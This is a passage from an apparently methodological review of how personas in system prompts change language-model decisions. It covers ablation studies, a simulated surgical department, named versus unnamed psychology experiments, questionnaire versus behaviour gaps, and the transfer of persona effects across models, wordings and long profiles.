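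The upper limit assumes that whenever a persona changes an action, the new action fits the persona. If both assumptions hold, no action should differ from the one taken without the persona and also fail to fit the persona. But 8 of GPT's 100 decisions do both, and the share ranges from 6% to 9% across the models. Unless the judge mislabelled all of these actions, at least one assumption is sometimes false, so the limits aren't strict.

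Comparing averages avoids much of the problem. GPT's action fit the persona in 74% of decisions without the card and 86% with it, a persona effect of 12 percentage points. Chance moves some decisions towards the persona and others away from it, and these changes cancel out on average, whereas efficacy counts only the first kind. Calculated in this way, the effect was also about 12 points for DeepSeek, 10 for Claude and Qwen, 8 for Kimi and just 2 for Gemini. (These figures still leave out whatever the persona contributed through the history.)

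A single model made every judgment, so its errors add to the uncertainty. Three of the study's authors labelled 300 decisions, and the judge agreed with their majority label at least as well as they agreed with one another. That is a modest standard, because they agreed only moderately on the steps. On a subsample of 150 decisions that included both actions, efficacy was 0.18 by the human labels and 0.25 by the judge's. The sample was chosen to contain many disagreements between persona and default, so neither figure applies to the whole study, but the gap suggests that the judge may find too many changes.

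Other researchers have measured chance differences by repeating the same prompt. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) compared the brands that chatbots recommended to different kinds of customer. The overlap between two sets of recommendations (the brands on both, divided by the brands on either) was 0.50 to 0.61 when the prompt was the same and 0.22 to 0.35 when the persona was different, so changing the persona had a larger effect than chance. *Instability Floors* (2026) uses repeated runs of one reference condition to separate bias from noise in clinical agents. The equivalent for ANIMASK would be to rerun each decision with the persona still in place and measure how often the step changes.

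### Removing one layer at a time

Deleting a whole persona can't show which part of it mattered. In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) removed parts of the personas in a simulated social network. The network's 500 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, read posts, shared news and chose whom to follow. Their personas came from an American election survey and included age, job, religion, hobbies and politics.

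The researchers removed three political layers cumulatively. They first deleted the lists of people and groups that the agent loved or hated, then its party ("You are a strong Democrat"), and finally its vote in 2020. General leanings such as "slightly liberal" stayed. They ran each version ten times and measured political separation with the E-I index:

EI = (links between parties − links within parties) / (all links)

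The index is −1 if agents follow only members of their own party, and 0 if half of all links cross party lines. When Michailidis and Santos removed the layers only from the profiles that other agents could see, the index hardly changed. When they also removed them from the agents' own prompts, links between the parties increased significantly once the love and hate lists and the party were gone, and increased further without the vote. The persona in each agent's own prompt was therefore the main reason the network had separated by party.

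Michailidis and Santos, who call these results preliminary, attribute the separation to models treating persona statements as instructions. This is plausible because telling an agent that it hates Donald Trump implies a good deal about whom it should follow. But the deletions also removed information about the agent's politics, and a model might reasonably act differently without that information.

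Removing layers in a single order doesn't show how much each one contributes. For example, "You love Joe Biden" and "You are a strong Democrat" convey much the same thing. If either sentence alone is enough to keep an agent away from Republicans, the agent's behavior won't change until both are deleted, and whichever is deleted last will appear responsible for the whole effect.

Deleting one part at a time and then restoring it has the opposite weakness, because it can make each part seem unnecessary. *PersonaForge* (2026) did this with 40 personas for simulated users, removing personality traits, human flaws, behaviour settings and memory in turn. The remaining parts partly compensated for most deletions, but the simulation got much worse when all four were removed. With three layers, an experimenter can test all eight combinations, which shows what each layer does alone and how much the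 layers overlap.

A single deletion can still show that a part isn't needed for a particular result. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) removed all demographic details from simulated users and left only their values. Those values still drifted little over the conversations, so the demographic details weren't needed to keep them stable.

### Rules and traits in a clinical decision

*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses two versions of each persona to separate its character from its instructions. One version contains rules of conduct, and the other describes only traits and motives.

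Seven agents in a simulated spine surgery department discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, a compression of the spinal cord in the neck. The agents reported each case and assessed its risks once, and every later run reused those statements word for word. A deputy and a rehabilitation physician then argued about the options, and the chair decided whether to operate now, investigate further or treat without surgery. The chair had either no persona or a consultative, autocratic or avoidant one. Every role except the radiologist used DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

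With rules, the autocratic chair chose to operate now in 93% of runs and the avoidant chair in 2%, compared with 57% for the chair without a persona. The consultative persona, at 52%, made no detectable difference. In nearly all runs the chair still planned surgery eventually, so the personas mainly changed its timing.

The trait-only prompts couldn't name the measured actions, because Bai and colleagues banned words such as "surgery", "test", "family" and "delay". They then measured separate components of each persona (a red flag is a finding that might call for a different diagnosis or plan):

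| Chair and behaviour | No persona | Rules | Traits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic: operates now | 57% | 93% | 77.5% |
| Autocratic: tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autocratic: red flags left unaddressed | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| Autocratic: plan has a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant: investigates further first | 42% | 95% | 82.5% |
| Avoidant: tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
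| Avoidant: involves the family in deciding | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

On the decision to operate now, the trait-only version had 57% as large an effect as the rules for the autocratic chair and 76% as large for the avoidant chair. This is good evidence that a persona can change a decision it doesn't mention. The trait-only version was a new text, not the rules with some sentences deleted, so these percentages aren't the share of the rules' effect that is due to traits.

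The rules almost fully explain some of the other results. Under them, the autocratic chair had to avoid setting out elaborate contingencies, and the avoidant chair had to shift the weight of the decision onto the family. Both behaviours nearly disappeared when the rules were removed. But the chair didn't always do what the rules said. The avoidant chair was also supposed to prefer the non-operative option, yet it chose treatment without surgery in only 3% of runs and ordered more tests instead.

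Some trait descriptions came close to the measured behaviour even without the banned words. The avoidant chair was told that it tends to freeze when a situation demands one person's bold call, which nearly describes putting off an operation. But other equally suggestive descriptions had little effect. The autocratic chair was told that it was inclined to stop weighing further evidence, but it ignored no more red flags than the chair without a persona. The avoidant chair was told that it liked to spread responsibility across as many people as possible, but it involved the family in only 3 of 40 runs.

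Bai and colleagues point out that the missing behaviours would all break a norm of clinical practice, whereas deciding sooner or ordering another test would not. Training may have stopped the model from breaking such norms unless a prompt instructs it to. They haven't tested this explanation, and suggest repeating the experiment on models with less of that training.

This study also measured how much decisions varied by chance between runs, which ANIMASK did not. Without a persona, the first two runs of a case gave different decisions in 40% of cases, even with identical prompts. Bai and colleagues ran every case three times under each set of rules and twice under each set of traits, and compared how often the model decided to operate. With rules, the autocratic chair decided to operate more often than the chair without a persona in 13 of the 20 cases and less often in none.

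All three runs agreed in 85% of cases with the autocratic chair, compared with 50% without a persona. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because the autocratic chair chose to operate in 56 of its 60 runs (93%). If each decision were an independent draw at that rate, three runs would agree in (56/60)³ + (4/60)³ ≈ 81% of cases. The persona mostly pushed the chair towards operating, and did not make it much more reliable at distinguishing between cases.

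The experiment doesn't isolate the chair completely, because the deputy's prompt changed as well. In the rules version, the deputy facing an autocratic chair was instructed to offer one option and soften its disagreement, and its objections fell from 3.4 per run to 1.0. The chair may have operated more often partly because it received fewer objections. In the trait-only version, the deputy raised 3.0 objections, almost as many as without a persona, and the chair still operated 21 percentage points more often. At least that part of the effect probably came from the chair's own persona.

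## Why experimenters use simplified environments

In the spine-surgery experiment, the chair's decisions depended partly on its deputy, another language model whose prompt changed along with the chair's. An experimenter can remove this confound by writing the deputy's lines in advance. Every chair then gets the same objections in the same order, so a difference between two chairs can't be due to the deputy. But a scripted deputy can't press harder when the chair wavers or give up after being ignored, so the experiment no longer shows how a domineering chair wears down a colleague. The other common simplifications involve similar trade-offs.

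### What each simplification removes

A fixed menu of actions, like the one in the three matched games, gives every persona the same opportunities. The experimenter can also count actions directly, so a judge model's mistakes can't explain the result. But a menu doesn't show which actions the model would generate without one. For example, a cautious engineer might copy the payment system to a spare machine and try the update there first. If the menu offers only "install", "refuse" and "read the logs", a persona that mainly changes which ideas the model generates will seem to have no effect.

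A forced choice is stricter because the model has to pick A or B, so a talkative persona can't appear more cautious just by adding more warnings. But the model also can't ask a question, set a condition or decline, and declining is sometimes the most important result. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked a model to divide points between two groups and answer in a fixed format. The software initially counted refusals as formatting errors because it looked for straight apostrophes and the model used curly ones. Until Bose fixed this, the error hid refusals in up to 24% of runs, depending on the condition.

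Single-turn tests end after one answer, so the conversation histories of two personas can't diverge. But these tests can't show whether a persona's influence fades over a long conversation or builds up as the model acts on its own earlier choices.

Clearing the model's memory between decisions keeps its answers independent. Otherwise, a model that happened to refuse the first request might refuse the second for consistency, and one chance event would look like a stable trait. However, deployed agents often keep notes and files, and users expect them to remember earlier agreements. Clearing the memory also removes the part of the persona effect that depends on the interaction history.

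Questionnaires are the simplest environment. The model rates statements about its own character on a fixed scale instead of performing a task, so differences in skill are less likely to explain the scores. Experimenters can also compare the scores with decades of human answers collected by psychologists. But the model is only describing itself, so predicting its behavior from the scores requires assuming that the description is accurate.

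### Questionnaires compared with actions

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested that assumption on twelve models, ranging from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They gave each model two personas, one agreeable and one high in self-regulation (self-control and persistence towards goals). They wrote three versions of each persona from trait words and compared them with default system prompts.

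Every persona answered personality questionnaires and did one task. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the agreeable persona a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether it switched sides. The self-regulation persona played a version of a game with 32 face-down cards, in which turning over more cards means taking more risk. Kocielnik and colleagues later used the game in their steering experiment.

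The researchers then used a regression to predict from the scores whether the prompt included the persona. When a score rises by one standard deviation, the log-odds that the persona was present change by β, so the odds are multiplied by e^β. If β is zero, the score does not help predict whether the persona was present.

| Persona | Score | β across the three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Agreeableness questionnaire | 3.6 to 4.4 |
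| Agreeable | Sycophancy task | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-regulation questionnaire | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking task | −0.14 to 0.20 |

In the comparison that Han and colleagues highlight, β was 3.95 for the agreeableness questionnaire and 0.03 for sycophancy. A rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by about 52 for the questionnaire and by 1.03 for the sycophancy task. The link with sycophancy was statistically significant in at least one wording, but the link with risk-taking never was.

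A likely reason is that the questionnaire and the persona prompt describe the trait in much the same terms. A model told it is cooperative can describe itself that way by repeating the prompt, but in the dilemma it has to infer what a cooperative person would do when someone disagrees. Similarly, in the steering experiment, vectors built from descriptions of a person changed questionnaire answers but not choices in the games. The two studies share several authors, so an independent replication would be useful.

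The coefficients measure how well a score reveals the persona, not how many decisions the persona changed. They also pool all twelve models, so an increase in sycophancy in some models could cancel a decrease in others. The prediction about the card game is debatable too. It comes from studies in which people with more self-control took fewer risks, but a self-controlled player might work out the odds and turn over as many cards as the odds justify.

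Han and colleagues also compared questionnaires with behaviour under the default prompts, adding tests of stereotyping and honesty. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from studies of people, where chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction. The study tested no reasoning models, so the gap between questionnaires and behaviour may be smaller in current systems. Even so, a change in questionnaire scores isn't enough to show that a persona has changed what a model does. The study also compares two simplified environments with each other, since a card game differs from deployment too.

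### Cost and statistical power

Simplified tests also take much less compute. Bose crossed two ways of presenting each experiment with two kinds of content and three persona conditions, which makes 12 cells. With 20 repetitions of 8 items, the design takes 1,920 model calls per experiment for each model. If each trial were a forty-turn conversation, it would take 76,800 calls, and the later calls would each process a long history. Even with short trials, Bose dropped a fourth model because the provider kept limiting requests, and ran four of the five main experiments on only one model.

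A cell in this design has at most 160 answers. When rates are near one half, the margin of error for a difference between two cells is about 11 percentage points, too wide to detect a persona effect of 5 points.

More runs don't help if they all use the same few scenarios. Suppose the persona effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of s. An experiment with k scenarios and r runs per scenario in each condition has a standard error of roughly

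√(s²/k + 0.5/(kr))

when the measured rates are near one half. Increasing r reduces only the second term. Suppose s is 15 percentage points and the budget allows 200 runs per condition. With five scenarios of 40 runs each, the 95% margin is about 16 points either way. With 100 scenarios of two runs each, it is about 10. Even unlimited runs of the five scenarios would leave a margin of 13 points.

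This is a good statistical reason to keep tests short, because writing a hundred one-paragraph decisions is far easier than building a hundred working company systems. Short tests don't guarantee variety, though. Bose's framing experiment, described below, used one fixed scenario for each kind of content, so its 160 answers per cell measure the effect precisely in that scenario but provide little evidence of how much it would vary in others.

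### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

The best-known argument that an unrealistic experiment can be informative comes from the psychologist Douglas Mook's 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*. Mook argued that critics who fault an experiment for its artificial setting often wrongly assume it was meant to predict what happens outside the laboratory. Many experiments are instead meant to show that something can happen, even if it rarely does, or to test a theory's predictions under particular conditions. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) later called his argument a "particularly elegant response" to the complaint that laboratory studies are artificial.

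Many claims in persona research are about what can happen. Bai and colleagues showed that a description of a surgeon's character can change when the surgeon decides to operate, even if the description never mentions surgery. One well-controlled case is enough to establish this, and the simulated department doesn't have to resemble a real hospital. Mook adds that artificial conditions sometimes make a finding stronger. A real hospital probably wouldn't ban the word "surgery" from a surgeon's instructions, but the ban makes the result persuasive because it rules out an explicit order to operate.

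Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, explains how an artificial experiment can test a theory. The theory predicts that a certain observation will appear under certain conditions. The experimenter creates those conditions, and if the observation doesn't appear, the theory is false. If it does appear, the theory could still be wrong. For example, the theory that a persona gives a model a fixed way of investigating problems predicts a similar pattern of actions in all three matched games. GPT-4o's patterns differed between games, which counts against the theory for that model, even though people don't use it for tasks like finding stolen diamonds in a mansion.

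Chow argues that realism can make a test worse. A road is wet, and we want to know whether it rained or someone washed the road. We could check the streets of a nearby town or the leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree. The streets are more like the road, but wet leaves are better evidence of rain because someone might have washed the streets too.

Simplified environments also help experimenters tell whether a model has adopted a character's general preferences or is only following an instruction in the character's description. If the cautious engineer's description includes the phrase "always tests first", another request to install untested software would be realistic but wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a refusal. In a simple gamble with nothing to test, only a general preference for caution predicts a smaller bet.

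### Where the defence fails

Mook's argument doesn't cover experiments that people use to predict the size or frequency of a behaviour in deployment. Let q(s) be the share of real use that consists of situation s, and Δ(s) the persona effect in that situation. The average persona effect in deployment is then

Σ q(s) Δ(s)

An experimenter can show that an effect is possible by finding one situation where Δ(s) isn't zero, however small q(s) is. Predicting the average effect requires knowing the effects in common situations and having a good estimate of how common each one is. Suppose the cautious engineer refuses irreversible requests 30 percentage points more often than the baseline and treats all other requests the same. An experiment that uses only irreversible requests will correctly measure an effect of 30 points. If such requests make up 2% of those the engineer receives in deployment,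 the average effect there is 0.6 points.

An experiment can also underestimate the persona's effect if it leaves out the situations where the persona matters most. Brunswik's representative design guards against both errors by sampling the situations. *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (2005) argues that tests in abstract environments logically generalise only to other abstract environments.

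Chow would object that we need a specific reason to think a theory will fail in a new setting, beyond the setting being different. For language models we often have one, because the wording of a persona, the position of a sentence in the prompt and the story around a task have all changed persona effects in the experiments described so far. Anyone who applies a result from a simplified test to a product has to explain why none of these would change it.

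The defence of simplified environments is also weaker for negative results. If an agreeable persona makes one model more sycophantic in one artificial task, we know the effect is possible. If the persona makes no difference, as in most of the comparisons by Han and colleagues, it might still make one in a longer conversation or with a more insistent user.

### When the prompt names the experiment

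Classic psychology experiments make convenient simplified environments because they are short and have well-known human results. The trouble is that models' training text describes these experiments, along with what participants usually do. A model may therefore reproduce the expected result because it recognises the experiment. (Models can also notice that they are being tested in more realistic settings, which a later section covers.)

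Bose designed the PsyAgentBench benchmark to separate these possibilities. In the named version of each experiment, Bose told the model, for example, that it was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. The unnamed version presented the same task as a routine exercise. The content was either the textbook version or an invented equivalent, such as strings of symbols instead of lines. The model had no persona, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or a disagreeable one ("skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others"). Bose ran every combination with 20 random seeds and released 41,904 trials from seven experiments, two of which did not work with language models.

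The other five were:

- **Conformity:** five scripted participants give the same wrong answer to an easy question before the model answers.
- **Anchoring:** the model sees a number before it estimates a quantity. The index is 0 if the number has no influence and 1 if the estimate follows it completely.
- **Framing:** the prompt describes the same choice between a sure option and a gamble in terms of gains or losses. The effect is the difference in how often the model takes the sure option.
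- **Sunk cost:** the model decides whether to continue a project with poor prospects, with or without being told about past investment.
- **Minimal groups:** the model divides points between two groups formed on a trivial basis, such as a coin flip.

These results are for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, run without a persona. The last column gives the human results that Bose used for comparison.

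| Experiment | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 0% | 83% | 39% | 37% |
| Anchoring index | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Framing effect | 2 points | 2 points | 62 points | 79 points | 50 points |
| Sunk-cost effect | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 35 points |
| Minimal groups: refusals | 14% | 19% | 24% | 10% | – |

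The conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In the conformity transcripts, gpt-oss-120B sometimes gave the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. Without a persona, two smaller Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

The anchor had no effect on the model's answers to general-knowledge questions but almost completely determined its estimates of invented quantities. Bose points out that this may be reasonable, because the anchor is the only information available about an invented quantity. The sunk-cost result is also less surprising than it looks, because the prompt stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective.

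The main finding of the minimal-group experiment was that the model sometimes refused to divide the points. When it did divide them in the named version, it favoured its own group somewhat less than people do. But the refusal rate differed across conditions, so comparing the remaining answers isn't reliable.

### What the name does

One explanation for the conformity result is that the model recognised the experiment and did what participants are known to do. Another is that the name "conformity experiment" worked as an instruction. The name describes the behaviour being counted, so a model might respond to the word "conformity" without knowing anything about Asch. Bose regards both explanations as open.

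The word "framing" alone is a less convincing explanation for the framing result, because it doesn't indicate which option to choose. A model would also need to know that people tend to take the sure option when the prompt describes gains and the gamble when it describes losses. The effect was larger with invented content than in the textbook scenario, which a memorised answer to that scenario wouldn't explain. The model may have learned the general pattern of a framing experiment and applied it to new material. Naming the sunk-cost experiment changed nothing, so the model doesn't produce every effect that a prompt names.

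Bose proposes mislabelling the task, for example by telling the model that the conformity task is an anchoring study, to see whether its behaviour follows the label or the task. Another useful test would mention "Asch's line experiment" but leave out the word "conformity". If the model still conformed, the word "conformity" couldn't be the cause.

The results with agreeable personas are more troubling for persona research. In the named conformity experiment, the agreeable persona raised conformity in Llama 3.3 70B from 0.4% to 46% with textbook content, but only from 0% to 4% with invented content. A researcher who had used only textbook content would have reported a persona effect more than ten times as large. In gpt-oss-120B, the effect was instead larger with invented content (47 points, from 39% to 86%) than with textbook content (13 points, from 83% to 97%). One reason is that conformity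 with textbook content was already so high that the persona could add little. The two kinds of content also aren't perfectly matched, because the symbol task was harder for the Llama models, which had error rates of up to 10% even without the group.

The disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models and reversed the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B, to −32 points with textbook content and −46 with invented content. These large changes in the models' choices seem to contradict Han and colleagues, but Bose's persona sentences come close to naming the behaviour. Describing a model as "comfortable disagreeing with others" practically tells it how to respond to a group that is wrong. Bose therefore attributes these results to two particular sentences, not to agreeableness as a trait.

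One of the two failed experiments tested reciprocity, the tendency to return favours. Another participant either did the model a favour or didn't, then asked for something costly. The agreeable persona always agreed and the disagreeable one almost never did, with or without the favour. The persona effect was so close to the maximum of 100 percentage points that the experiment could not measure reciprocity.

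The other failure concerned the false-consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their views. Bose compared the model's estimates with the views of the other respondents, but these were all runs of the same model and mostly agreed with one another, so the model seemed to underestimate agreement. Repeated runs are good for measuring one model's behaviour precisely, but they don't form a varied population.

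### What persona studies report about their settings

To judge whether Mook's defence applies to an experiment, readers need to know what the researchers want to generalise to. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) checked how often persona studies provide this information, reviewing 63 peer-reviewed papers published at leading conferences between January 2023 and April 2025. Two researchers assessed each paper. The team also turned its criteria into a six-part reporting checklist.

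| Part of the checklist | What a study should state | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The task, the capability tested and the field of use | 44% studied personalisation broadly, and 16% a specific field such as healthcare |
| Population | Whom the personas represent, with which attributes and in what format | 43% targeted an undifferentiated general population |
| Data source | Where the personas came from and how the researchers built them | 33% reused an existing dataset unchanged, and 16% made minor changes |
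| Ecological validity | Whether the personas match real users and the interaction resembles real use | 35% discussed representativeness, and 60% used fully constructed interactions |
| Reproducibility | Whether the code, full dataset and documentation are available | 70% linked to a code repository |
| Generalisability | Baselines, funding, ethics, limitations and the authors' own perspective | None discussed how the authors' backgrounds might have shaped the work |

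The 60% refers to settings that Batzner and colleagues considered unlikely to reflect how users naturally interact with models. Their example is a prompt that begins "Suppose there is a person who is politically liberal", since users rarely introduce themselves that way. This criticism applies better to personas that stand for users than to roles assigned to the model. Developers do write "You are a cautious engineer" in system prompts, so that sentence can be realistic even when the task that follows is not.

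The review probably missed some relevant work because it searched only for papers with "persona" in the title or abstract and excluded workshop papers and preprints. Its percentages describe what researchers reported, so a paper that never discusses representativeness may still have used representative personas.

A study could complete Batzner and colleagues' checklist and still not isolate a persona effect, because they were mainly concerned with whether personas represent people. They assessed baselines by looking for comparisons with existing methods, datasets and social groups, but not specifically for a condition without a persona. Researchers studying persona effects should also report the exact baseline prompt, the number of scenarios, the number of runs per scenario and how they counted refusals. They should state whether they claim that an effect can happen or that it happens often,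 because only the second claim requires situations that represent real use.

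## Transfer to new questions, wordings, models and longer profiles

Suppose a developer has used a hundred short questions to measure how much "You are a cautious engineer" changes a model's decisions. Those measurements may no longer hold if the provider releases a new version of the model, a colleague rewrites the prompt, or the sentence becomes one line in a three-page character description. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well persona effects measured in one setting predict those in another.

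### Measuring effects in log odds

Each prompt began with four worked examples to show the model the format, followed by one persona statement, such as "You accept moderate risk", a situation and two options, A and B. In one question, the options were a neighbourhood clean-up and an exhibition. The researchers read off the probabilities that the model gave to A and B as its next token, instead of sampling many answers. This takes one pass through the network and has no sampling error.

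They expressed the model's preference as log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

z = log(P(A) / P(B))

The log odds are zero when both answers are equally likely and positive when the model prefers A. The persona effect is then a difference in log odds, here between two levels of risk tolerance:

d = z(high risk tolerance) − z(low risk tolerance)

An effect of 1.0 in log odds moves the probability of a choice from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. These two shifts are equal on this scale, which makes it easier to compare models that start from different preferences.

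### Scaling, reuse and refitting

Zhou and colleagues studied seven pairs of checkpoints (saved model weights) from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base checkpoint, saved after pre-training alone, and a later checkpoint of the same model, saved after further training. If x is a persona effect in the base checkpoint and y is the same effect in the later one, the gain g is the number multiplied by x to predict y. They compared four ways of choosing g.

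| Method | Predicted effect | What comes from the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scaling | g·x | One multiplier for every attribute |
| One-parameter reuse | β·g(old)·x | One multiplier, while the ratios between attributes come from the old setting |
| Two-parameter reuse | (u + v·g(old))·x | The average gain, and how strongly to apply the old differences between attributes |
| Refitting | g(new)·x | A separate gain for each combination of attribute and type of question |

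In an invented example, risk tolerance and gender each have an effect of 1.0 in a base model, and effects of 2.0 and 1.0 after training. Shared scaling fits a multiplier of 1.5 and predicts 1.5 for both, whereas refitting recovers the correct gains of 2 and 1. If the gains in an earlier model were reversed, 1 for risk tolerance and 2 for gender, one-parameter reuse would keep the effect of gender twice as large as that of risk tolerance. Its best predictions would be 0.8 for risk tolerance and 1.6 for gender. In two-parameter reuse, setting v to zero removes the old differences and leaves shared scaling.

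The score for these predictions is Q²:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared effects)

Q² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction that personas have no effect. In the example, the squared effects add up to 5. Shared scaling makes two errors of 0.5, so its Q² is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.90. One-parameter reuse makes errors of 1.2 and 0.6, so its Q² is 1 − 1.8/5 = 0.64. Zhou and colleagues report differences in points, each worth 0.01 of Q², so reuse scores 26 points lower than shared scaling. Because the errors are squared, they remain large even at a good score. At a Q² of 0.75, the typical error is half the size of the typical effect.

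### New questions

The experiment used 287 statements to cover 57 attributes, ranging from age and country to diet, stress and media habits. The researchers estimated gains from 181 questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments, then predicted the persona effects on 45 new questions of the same three types. Refitting requires estimating 171 gains, one for each combination of attribute and question type.

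Shared scaling alone reached a Q² of 0.62 to 0.79 on the new questions. Separate gains did better in six of the seven pairs, but only two of the improvements were significant under the strictest test, which repeated the whole analysis on resampled questions and corrected for the seven comparisons. These were 3.1 points in OLMo-3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 1.3 points in Qwen2.5. Only OLMo-3's improvement stayed significant in every further check, including a chat format, reversed answer options and another 45 questions from a writer who hadn't seen the results.

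Even in OLMo-3, the typical error fell by only about 4%, from 1.054 to 1.010 log odds, where the typical effect was 1.72. Training had changed the attributes' effects unevenly, strengthening the persona effect in 157 of the 171 combinations but weakening the effect of gender for all three types of question. Still, most of what a researcher could predict came from the single multiplier.

How well shared scaling works also depends on the kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Zhou and colleagues could separate these stages in three model families. For fine-tuning, the error from shared scaling was 63% to 97% of the error from predicting no change. For DPO, it was only 22% to 31%. In OLMo-3, the two stages changed the persona effects by similar amounts, so DPO's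 better result there isn't just due to a smaller change. Fine-tuning seems to change which attributes matter most, while DPO mostly strengthens or weakens all their effects together.

### Other models

The seven pairs allow 42 transfers, each applying the gains from one pair to another. One-parameter reuse predicted worse than shared scaling in 40 of them, significantly so in 29, and was never significantly better. In OLMo-3, refitting improved on shared scaling by 3.1 points, but using gains from the other six pairs was 1.8 points worse than shared scaling on average.

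Two-parameter reuse removed all the significant losses, but it did not significantly improve on shared scaling in any direction, and the median improvement was 0.03 points. The benefit came from adjusting the overall level to the new model, which shared scaling does without borrowing anything. A researcher who tried only this version and compared it with the unadjusted old gains would have thought the borrowed pattern was useful.

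Zhou and colleagues simulated errors in estimating the borrowed gains and found that they accounted for a median of only 8% of the gap between one-parameter reuse and refitting. The borrowed gains were still somewhat informative. In 34 of the 42 transfers, they predicted better than the same gains did on average when shuffled among the attributes.

Although results were worse in 40 of 42 cases, the median loss was small, at 1.9 points from a starting Q² of at least 0.62. Every method in this comparison began with the new model's own base effects, which accounted for most of the predictive accuracy. A developer who switches models usually has no base checkpoint, only effects measured on the old model. The researchers also tested this case by multiplying one trained model's persona effects by a single number to predict another's. The median Q² was 0.47, which means the typical error was almost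 three-quarters the size of the typical effect. The best transfer, at 0.70, was from Tülu to Llama-3.1, two models built on the same base.

The 42 transfers aren't 42 independent experiments, because all the models answered the same questions and some share an ancestor.

### New wordings, examples and countries

Zhou and colleagues then kept the same models but changed the prompt. The original prompt addressed the model as the persona, while the new one described a respondent in the third person and asked for that respondent's choice. Refitting predicted the new persona effects significantly better than one-parameter reuse in all six pairs they tested, by 0.8 to 3.9 points, and significantly better than two-parameter reuse in three of them.

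For a developer, this problem involves one trained model and two prompts. The table shows how well effects measured with the old wording predicted effects measured with the new wording, on new questions.

| Model | Old effects unchanged | One multiplier | Refitted gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.749 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
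| Qwen3 | 0.279 | 0.810 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.779 |
| Tülu | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.839 |

In Qwen3, the new wording changed the size of the effects much more than their pattern, so one multiplier restores nearly all of the old measurement, most of which had appeared lost. In OLMo-3, a multiplier doesn't help at all, while separate gains add almost 5 points. Only measurements under the new wording can show which of these has happened. Even with refitted gains, the typical error is 40% to 50% of the typical effect, because an attribute's effect also varies from question to question.

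A separate test in OLMo-3 and Tülu does not support one obvious explanation, the change of perspective. Gains from prompts with the same perspective as the new prompt predicted no better than gains from prompts with the other perspective.

Comparing the two sets of gains directly is a poor substitute for testing predictions. When both the wording and the examples changed, the old and new gains correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 without first subtracting their averages, but at only 0.15 to 0.63 after subtracting them. The first figures are high mostly because the gains are positive. For example, without that subtraction, gains of 1.1 and 0.9 correlate at 0.98 with gains of 0.9 and 1.1, even though the two patterns are opposites.

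Other changes hurt transfer less. When only the four worked examples changed, and if we treat the old gains as known exactly, one-parameter reuse significantly beat shared scaling in four of six pairs, by 0.6 to 2.1 points. In a separate experiment with 16 attributes and five models, the researchers transferred gains between prompts that placed the persona in the United States, Argentina, Germany, Australia or India. Reuse beat shared scaling in all five models and came within about 0.2 points of refitting. The prompts were all in English and only named the country, so the result doesn't show that findings carry over between people in those countries.

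### The cost of measuring again

Refitting requires enough new questions to estimate each gain reliably. With eight per attribute, the estimates were so noisy that refitting did worse than one-parameter reuse in all twelve settings that Zhou and colleagues tried (six models, each with two new prompts). A compromise is to estimate new gains while penalising large departures from the old ones. This beat one-parameter reuse at every number of questions tested, and with 64 per attribute it also beat two-parameter reuse in all twelve settings.

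The old gains probably contributed little to the compromise's success, since it worked about equally well when the researchers penalised departures from one common gain, which uses no old data. Caution about noisy estimates was what helped. Measuring 287 statements on 64 questions in two checkpoints takes about 36,700 prompts, but each needs only a one-letter answer, so the measurement takes far less compute than the same number of agent sessions.

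### One trait inside a full profile

Real character descriptions often run to several pages, so Zhou and colleagues also measured the effects of single traits inside full profiles. The profiles came from DeepPersona, which generates detailed synthetic characters, and the longest prompt had 3,836 tokens. In each profile, they either added one line about a trait or replaced one entry, such as a religious belief, and left everything else the same.

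In the base models, a trait kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had by itself. An isolated effect of 1.0 log odds moves the probability of a choice from 50% to 73%, while 2% to 10% of that effect moves it to between 50.5% and 52.5%. An experimenter who sampled answers would need about 3,000 runs per condition for a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, and about 77,000 for half a point.

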